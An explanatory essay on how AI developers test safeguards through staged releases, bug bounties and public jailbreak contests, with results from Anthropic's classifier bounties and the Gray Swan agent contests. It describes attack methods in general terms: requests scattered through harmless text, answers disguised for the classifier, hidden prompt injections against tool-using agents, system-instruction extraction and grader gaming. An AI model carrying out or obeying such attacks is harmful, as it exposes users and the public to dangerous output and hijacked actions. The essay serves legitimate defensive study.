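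This second case fits the evidence fairly well. The easy attacks, such as public jailbreaks and simple recombinations of them, now mostly fail against the best-defended models, but experts with good access keep finding others that work. More testing therefore protects best against people who copy methods or spend an afternoon trying, and much less against a skilled team with time and money.

A developer loses much of the benefit of the added time if it stops watching for attacks after launch. An attacker who needs 111 hours of failed attempts leaves many more traces than one who needs nine. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for such traces, and OpenAI continues automated red teaming after a launch.

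The estimate borrowed from ecologists can also help a developer decide what to do next. If repeated testing keeps finding variations on a few kinds of jailbreak, the developer should look for a defence against each kind instead of blocking the variations one by one. UK AISI's expectation of "similar jailbreaks" in GPT-5.6 suggests that OpenAI's fixes may have stopped particular attacks but not close variations on them.

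## Does releasing a system in stages help?

Staged release means opening a system to successively larger groups of users. After testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access 13 days before releasing it to the public. Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to selected organisations since April 2026. Staged release limits the damage a new system can do while the group is small, but it often reveals little about hostile users, because developers tend to choose users they trust for the first group.

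### The argument for stages

Suppose a new chatbot has a flaw that will harm one user in 1,000 during the first week. If a million people get the chatbot on launch day, the flaw will harm about 1,000 of them, but if the developer admits only 10,000 people at first, it will harm about ten. The developer can then fix the flaw before admitting the next 100,000, and use that larger group to look for flaws too rare to have shown up earlier.

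Releasing a system in stages helps only if the early users resemble the later ones, since a flaw that nobody in the first group triggers will stay hidden. Somebody also has to notice when a flaw is triggered, which is easy when the victims complain and much harder when the users themselves are misusing the system. The developer must also be willing to delay the next stage, even if it has already announced a date. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no standard length for a stage and wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

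### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It initially withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It staged the release by model size rather than by limiting who had access. OpenAI made the smallest of the four versions public in February and released larger ones in May, August and November. The last was about twelve times the size of the first.

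*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and it formed partnerships with four research institutions. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage. Its partners at Cornell University found that further increases in the model's size brought smaller gains in its ability to fool human readers.

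These findings made OpenAI more confident about releasing the largest version, but they can't show that releasing it in stages prevented any misuse. GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless, or the delay may have deterred people who would otherwise have misused it. Solaiman and colleagues warned that states and sophisticated criminal groups were the hardest to observe, and thought that staging would mostly affect attackers with low or moderate skill.

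Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University had built their own versions of GPT-2. One student decided not to publish, but another group released its version. Releasing a system in stages gives a developer extra time only until someone else releases a similar one.

### GPT-3 and its waiting list

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to users in stages, starting in June 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and let approved developers connect their software to it. This allowed OpenAI to monitor how developers used the model and cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had downloaded it. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using its models, and said better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

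The most useful discovery was that OpenAI had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. It had concentrated on misleading political content, but *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

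OpenAI published this review four months after the waiting list ended, so some of its lessons may come from the period of open access. But a red team working from OpenAI's original list of concerns would probably have spent little time on medical spam.

OpenAI vetted the developers it admitted, but not the people who used their products. Latitude, a start-up, got early access for AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that attracted more than 20,000 players a day. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that about nine months later, a new monitoring system showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children.

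Players had been posting about this fault since the game's early months, when it still ran on an older model. The fault therefore appeared early, as the argument for releasing in stages predicts, but OpenAI saw it only after building a tool to look for it. Latitude's hurried fix then annoyed harmless players, some of whom complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning.

### DALL-E 2

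OpenAI first opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022. By 18 May, early users had made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's checks had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That is at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images.

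Although the low rate was encouraging, it came from people who wanted to keep their access. OpenAI believed that asking them not to share realistic images of faces had worked, for example, but an anonymous troll has no reason to comply.

The early users were more helpful with faults that appear in ordinary use. Their reports of biased images helped OpenAI develop and evaluate a change to how DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

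By September the system had more than 1.5 million users, who made over 2 million images a day. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the end of the waiting list to lessons from real use, which had led to stronger filters against sexual and violent images. Competition may also have influenced the decision. VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney had opened its image generator to the public in July and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August.

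### The GPT-5.6 preview

In late June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, about two weeks after its order against Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order to create a voluntary system in which companies could give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026).

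According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company hoped to learn whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate customers could still do their normal work. Twenty approved companies could reveal a lot about whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work, but very little about misuse. OpenAI therefore also planned for outside experts to keep attacking the model during the preview.

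The preview ended with the public release on 9 July. That day OpenAI published a system card that opens with the six most important things to know about the models' safety. None of them is a failure that preview customers found. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose who those customers were, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resembled later users.

### Mythos and verified users

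Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, which was to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. In April 2026 it admitted more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, and it later added about 150 more. According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the programme, Anthropic's classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests. This made sense for security professionals, whose work would otherwise have set off constant false alarms. But it meant the programme couldn't test the blocking that Fable 5 would depend on two months later.

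*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon's cloud-computing division among the Glasswing partners, but in April Amazon's researchers had no blocking classifier to get past. They later found the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline. If Anthropic had given the partners Fable 5 with its safeguards on for two weeks before the public launch, Amazon might have reported its method while there was still time to discuss it with officials. Instead, Anthropic had to withdraw a model it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

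Restricted access to Mythos has since become a lasting arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but security teams and life scientists have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. Security teams can also apply for advanced functions on other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI similarly reserves its models' most sensitive cybersecurity and biological functions for trusted defenders.

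Access tiers of this kind make false alarms less of a problem, because a developer can be strict with unverified users without blocking verified professionals. The public may lose little in other fields. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

But verifying who a customer is doesn't show what its employees or users will do, as OpenAI found with Latitude's players, so monitoring still matters after a customer passes the check. Anthropic's 30-day data retention for Fable 5 also applies to Mythos by default, although some security customers can keep an existing exemption for now.

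### A thousand friendly users

Suppose a company gives its chatbot to 1,000 vetted partners, none of whom is hostile. The trial will produce no successful attacks, whether one attacker in 50 could break the safeguards or every attacker could. Running the trial for a year instead of a week would reveal more ordinary faults but almost nothing about attacks.

Now suppose the company replaces 100 of the partners with people it pays to attack the chatbot. If each has a one-in-50 chance of success, there is about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. If all 100 fail, the true success rate for attackers like them is probably below 3%.

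Admitting people at random from a public waiting list falls in between. If 1% of those on the list are hostile, a group of 1,000 will include about ten attackers, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them will succeed. Bing Chat's waiting list was open to anyone, and Kevin Liu extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions within a day of the announcement. A preview for vetted companies might never have included him.

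Invited attackers also report what they find, but a criminal who gets in early has good reason to behave well, keep a working exploit secret and use it after the general release, when an odd account is harder to spot. A trial can therefore appear free of abuse even with real attackers in it.

Anthropic invited attackers to test Fable 5 before release through its bug bounty. But invited attackers tend to look for dramatic failures, and Amazon's method was an ordinary request to repair code. A developer needs both attackers and typical customers in the early stages, and both should use the product with the safeguards it will have at launch.

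### Leaks and favoured customers

Limited releases can leak. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only on hosted computers, but somebody leaked the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, 12 days later. Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a Discord group got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

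Solaiman and colleagues recognised in 2019 that the risk of leaked access grows with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking access, 20 partners have about an 18% chance of at least one leak, and 200 partners have about an 87% chance. The need for a large and varied group of early users therefore conflicts with the need to prevent leaks.

A restriction can still help after a leak. A few dozen unauthorised users can do less damage than millions, and Solaiman argues that even an imperfect barrier makes sharing harder. How much the restriction helps also depends on what leaks. Anthropic can cut off an intruder who uses a model on its computers, but Stability AI could not recall copies of the weights. If anyone will eventually be able to download a model, releasing it in stages can delay misuse but can't reverse it. The developer can still run the model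 on its own computers and fix the problems it finds before publishing the weights.

Early customers also gain an advantage. A company with Mythos could repair its software with a tool its competitors lacked. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that private sharing could harm researchers with little computing power and create conflicts of interest. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview, which it accepted only as a short-term step. It argued that such a process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems.

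Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, defended the restriction on Mythos. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to fix them. If a browser's maker gets early access and fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser benefits, including the maker's competitors.

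This defence applies less well to GPT-5.6. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, judged the model much less capable than Mythos at cyberattacks. He argued that if its safeguards could distinguish defence from attack, releasing it as soon as possible would probably make the world safer, because defenders needed to get to work. The case for keeping a model from the public is strongest when the model is exceptionally dangerous and has few safeguards. Once a developer has added effective safeguards, each week of delay prevents less harm but hinders defenders just as much.

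### Learning from the public or testing on it

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it argues that AI improves step by step, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in real use. It contrasts this with its "outsized caution" over GPT-2. It also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

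One objection to staged release is that the public never agreed to take part in the test. Someone whom a chatbot defames, or whose face appears in a fake, may not even use the system. A company can also describe any careless launch as iterative deployment, since every product changes after release. OpenAI's experience with medical spam is a fair reply, but like the general case for launching early, it applies only when the harms are small and reversible and the company is watching closely.

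To make a release a planned trial rather than a careless launch, the company should decide beforehand who will read the reports, what they will count and which results would delay the next stage. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it described what it wanted to learn and promised a broad release in the coming weeks, but it named no result that would postpone that release.

Good evidence that staged release reduces misuse is hard to find. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it believed its approach had reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but it gave no figures. A simple comparison of staged and unstaged launches would mislead, because developers are more likely to stage the launches that worry them most, so staged launches could have more failures on average even if staging helps. Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion, another image generator released the same year, has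 a different problem. OpenAI kept control of its model while anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and that difference probably matters more than the length of a waiting list.

Developers could more easily check whether each serious failure after a general release had already appeared at an earlier stage. Bing Chat's hostility and AI Dungeon's sexual scenes involving children had both appeared earlier, but Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 apparently had not. Developers would need to get better at noticing failures if most had appeared earlier, or to admit different people to the early stages if few had.

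## Do bug bounties and public jailbreak contests help?

A developer can bring in attackers early by paying strangers to attack its system. Bounties have exposed flaws that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, but a contest in which nobody succeeds is weak evidence that a system is safe. In 2024 Anthropic ran a two-month bounty that produced no universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it let anyone try to jailbreak a similar system, and somebody found a universal jailbreak within a week.

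### Four ways to invite attackers

A standing bounty stays open all year. OpenAI has one for ordinary software flaws that now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An invited bounty admits only people the developer has vetted, and usually asks for one kind of flaw. Anyone can register for an open contest, where participants compete for prizes over days or weeks. A live event brings participants together in person, often at a conference.

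| Type | Who may enter | What earns a reward | Who judges | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bounty | Nearly anyone | Each valid flaw, with more for serious ones | The developer | Often the flaw, after the developer has had time to fix it |
| Invited bounty | Vetted applicants | Usually a universal jailbreak, with less for partial success | The developer | Usually nothing without the developer's consent |
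| Open contest | Anyone who registers | Being first, fastest or most successful | The organiser, often using a program | Varies; organisers often release totals and some attacks |
| Live event | People who attend | Points towards a prize | The organiser | Varies; organisers usually release a report later |

The types overlap. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, now has no closing date but still admits only people the company has chosen.

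Two events in 2023 each attracted thousands of people. HackAPrompt, an online contest organised by Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, drew more than 2,800 participants, who wrote over 600,000 prompts trying to make three language models ignore their instructions. In August, 2,244 people at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked models from eight companies in more than 17,000 conversations. Each session lasted 50 minutes, which suited beginners but left little time to develop a difficult attack.

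### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic began taking applications for its bounty in August 2024, and about 800 people applied. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and ran into the safeguards at least three times.

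Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind two safety classifiers, one that checked requests and one that checked answers as the model wrote them. Anthropic calls these Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

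A program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and passed it if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. For most of the bounty, participants then learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

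The bounty also revealed faults outside the classifiers. One report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak actually relied on a programming error, which let through up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, after a classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on weaknesses in the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that earned points just by being very long. The nine best reports may therefore make the safeguards look weaker than they were.

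But the system was unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website.

### The open challenge

Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and participants had to work through them in order. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

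Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic decided that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline, because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

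| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Open challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours in a week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | After submission, with one retry | Immediate, from an automated grader |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

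The figure of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who gave up earlier.

The open challenge probably involved fewer hours of attacks, so extra time does not explain its greater success. Its safeguards may have been easier to beat, since the earlier classifier blocked nearly half of all traffic and would have blocked many attacks as a result. Sharma and colleagues describe an improved version for chemical weapons that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The public probably attacked a similar version, though Anthropic did not give a refusal rate for the challenge.

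Immediate feedback must also have helped the participants, who could check their answers with the grader. As Anthropic pointed out, a criminal with a recipe for a chemical weapon can find out whether it is right only by trying to follow it, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and blocked new methods as they appeared.

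Opening the test to the public may have brought in someone who would never have applied for a private bounty. But the difference in results could also be luck. Suppose the two systems were equally strong, and participants found one universal jailbreak per 4,000 hours on average. The first test would then have had about a 31% chance of producing none, and the second about a 60% chance of producing at least one. The chance of both happening would be nearly one in five. To find out what caused the difference, Anthropic would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the grader to a random half of the participants.

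### How bounties changed the classifiers

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the classifiers. In May 2025 it invited researchers to test an unreleased update and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that testers found against the two-classifier design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Each classifier read only one side of the conversation, so it could miss the connection. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and the answer together, then reduced the computation needed by using a simple check to decide which conversations needed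 a closer look.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Safeguards | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
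| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is based on a single jailbreak. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The reduction in false alarms is much clearer. In a month of tests on real traffic, the final version flagged only 0.05% of requests.

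This is the best evidence that bounties improve safeguards, because outsiders found a weakness in the design and the developer changed the design instead of blocking each attack separately. It also shows that bounties can miss weaknesses. No participant found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The Gray Swan competitions

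The testing firm Gray Swan runs open contests on its Arena website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Each model had rules to follow and acted as an agent, an assistant that can use tools such as email or a payment system. In one of the 44 scenarios, contestants had to trick a shopping assistant into buying a gun, even though it had information that its customer was 14.

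Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got the models to break their rules more than 62,000 times. They shared $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A program judged the attacks first, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals, so the developers did not judge attacks on their own models.

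The results include several success rates that are easy to confuse. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, a figure useful for estimating how many future attacks will work. The organisers preferred to count successes per session, which could contain several attempts, and this gave 12.7%. Prompt injections hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way they were asked to try, so the success rate per target was 100%. That figure is useful for judging whether a persistent crowd will eventually succeed.

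The later contest described by Dziemian and colleagues focused on hidden prompt injections. An attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging.

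Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. Even so, participants beat Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all of them. Both rates could be misleading outside the contest. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would, but they had only one message to trigger it.

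The ranking of the models is more dependable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people.

The organisers also learned more from successful attacks on a strong model than from those on a weak one. They took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A company that learns how somebody beat the best-defended model may therefore have information that its competitors urgently need.

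In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, which again focused on hidden prompt injections. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. When the Arena opened in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said fewer people were able and willing to do it, and that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without the company's efforts. The new Arena has exercises for beginners and offers the best participants a route into paid testing.

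### New programmes and new people

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 software bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies. The rate of reports peaked within weeks of a programme's start and then declined roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since the start. By that formula, the rate is about 40% of its first-week level in the tenth week and about 16% in the hundredth.

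Programmes with twice as many participants received about 2.1 times as many valid reports. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and ways of thinking. Each person notices certain kinds of flaw, soon runs out of them in any one product, and does better by moving on. Each new programme in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. These are correlations, and a famous company with many flaws might attract both more participants and more reports. But the explanation fits Dziemian and colleagues' contest in the Arena, where a single participant contributed a whole family of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

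Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of focusing on those who have already done well, and to draw attention to major product changes. OpenAI's updated software bounty follows only the second recommendation. According to Pogorelec, it will run short campaigns that pay extra for newly launched features, but its loyalty scheme pays the largest bonuses to people who keep coming back.

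The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can usually repair a software flaw for good, but a fix for one jailbreak may leave close variations working, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. Software exploits also tend to work every time, whereas many of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. People can also reasonably disagree about whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous, while there is usually little doubt about whether somebody has broken into a database.

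Successes rose steadily during that contest, so it also gave no sign that jailbreaks run out in the same way. But the rise was partly because nobody fixed the models and participants could reuse a good method many times.

### Narrow targets and low pay

OpenAI's biology bounties show the usual terms for participants. The first, in July 2025, had ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that answered them all, or $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-5's bounty had the same prizes. The GPT-5.5 bounty had only five questions (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026) and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app (heise, *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*). In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

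Programmes like these may give a misleading picture by concentrating on universal jailbreaks. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's 2024 bounty had set this goal, because a jailbreak that answered some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, who can't fill in the missing steps themselves, but less reassuring for a trained chemist who needs help with only one. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered smaller rewards for partial success, but in its February 2025 announcement Anthropic mentioned only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and left the partial successes to the research paper.

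Bounties and contests pay modestly. OpenAI's top prize for breaking its biological safeguards is less than a third of what it may pay for an exceptional software flaw. In both Gray Swan contests, the prize fund came to about $86 per participant. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has warned that people might sell jailbreaks to criminals if reporting them doesn't pay well. A criminal gang could easily outbid $50,000. But a seller risks prison, and many testers wouldn't help criminals at any price, so a bounty can be useful without matching the criminal market, as long as it makes reporting worth the trouble.

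According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and points users to the feedback buttons in its products. But according to the article, developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and Google's buttons give users no way to describe a method. Developers may also fear lawsuits, since a written report of a danger could help a victim prove that the company knew about it.

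### Secrecy and self-grading

Everyone who joins OpenAI's biology bounty signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which in the 2025 and GPT-5.5 programmes covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. The public will hear that someone has won only if OpenAI decides to announce it. Anthropic's bounty for chemical and biological jailbreaks has a similar rule, which AI Frontiers considers a danger. A tester who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor or a government. The agreements can also put off the people a bounty most needs. One commenter on the website Hacker News was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask".

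There is still a good case for some secrecy. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make nerve agents is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and the answers stay dangerous afterwards. Even a method that no longer works can help an attacker find a close variation. For decades, security researchers have handled similar problems with an embargo, keeping a flaw private for a few months while the company repairs it. AI Frontiers recommends a similar embargo for jailbreaks. Testers would never publish full prompts or harmful answers, but they could describe the finding in general terms after a fix or a set period, and they could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would protect the public about as well as permanent silence does, while making it harder for the developer to hide a bad record.

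Outsiders also have to trust the developer to judge their attacks fairly. In February 2025 Anthropic alone decided which of the four winning methods was universal. It paid all four people and published its reasons, which is much more than most companies disclose. Anthropic also did its own investigation of Pliny's claim against Fable 5 and rejected the claim, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. AI Frontiers complains that participants often can't see the scoring criteria or appeal. Other organizers could fairly easily copy Gray Swan's arrangement, in which government experts hear appeals.

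On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, because criminals can't use a method they haven't heard of. But two equally powerful jailbreaks can get different ratings depending on whether the finder keeps them confidential, so the number of "critical" jailbreaks is a weaker measure of the safeguards than it seems.

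### Reporting without an NDA

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks with much looser terms. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. AI Frontiers suspects that government pressure explains why Anthropic is so much more open about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Another reason may be that publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders repair it, whereas a biological virus cannot be patched.

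Testers outside any programme also risk being banned or even sued by a developer, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

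Part of that shared system now exists. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. It sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software fixes between companies since 1988. The tool could have helped Rich Barton-Cooper, who reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. But CERT/CC can't make a developer fix anything, so the tool's value depends on whether companies respond.

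### Before the launch or after it?

A jailbreak reported before launch can't harm anybody if the developer fixes it in time. Anthropic has run several bounties early enough to allow this. Its May 2025 bounty tested unreleased classifiers and ended four days before a new bounty for Claude Opus 4 began. The Fable 5 bounty, covered in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, also produced its two narrow jailbreaks before the public had access.

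OpenAI's biology bounties have started later. Testers began work on GPT-5 on 16 September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), 40 days after its launch. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to the programme on the day of its public release. A late bounty can still be useful, because testers attack the same product that customers use and the developer can keep improving its safeguards. But any weakness the testers find has already been available to criminals for days or weeks.

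Testing earlier usually means testing with fewer people, because developers restrict access to unreleased models. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names were hidden, so the contest could include several that were not yet public. Anthropic's public challenge instead put new safeguards on an old model. Participants may recognise a hidden model by its style, and an old model can't reveal flaws that come with new abilities. But both methods let a developer test with a large crowd while it still has time to act on the results.

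### When nobody succeeds

A contest without a winner should reassure people mainly about attackers who resemble the contestants. The Fable 5 bounty drew 100,000 attempts. Setting aside the small success rate that the rule of three still allows, this was fair evidence that a moderately skilled person would not stumble on a universal jailbreak in the first few days, and nobody is known to have done so. It was much weaker evidence about experts. Within hours, UK AISI had a jailbreak that could get answers to single questions. Similarly, experts broke the two-stage classifiers that participants in another bounty had failed to break in 569,000 attempts.

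The terms of a contest matter as much as its size. If nobody wins, that is stronger evidence that the system resists attack when participants had good feedback, a prize worth several weeks of work and freedom to attack the complete product. It is weaker evidence when capable people refused to sign the NDA or kept a working jailbreak to themselves. Outsiders usually can't tell these situations apart, because in each case the developer reports that nobody won.

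Organisers could check how good their contestants are by secretly planting weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards. They might plant ten, some easy to find and some hard, that expose only harmless information, such as a cake recipe the system has been told to withhold. If participants find nine of the ten, they would probably have found most real weaknesses of similar difficulty too. But if they find only the two easiest, the lack of a winner on the dangerous questions is very weak evidence that the safeguards work.
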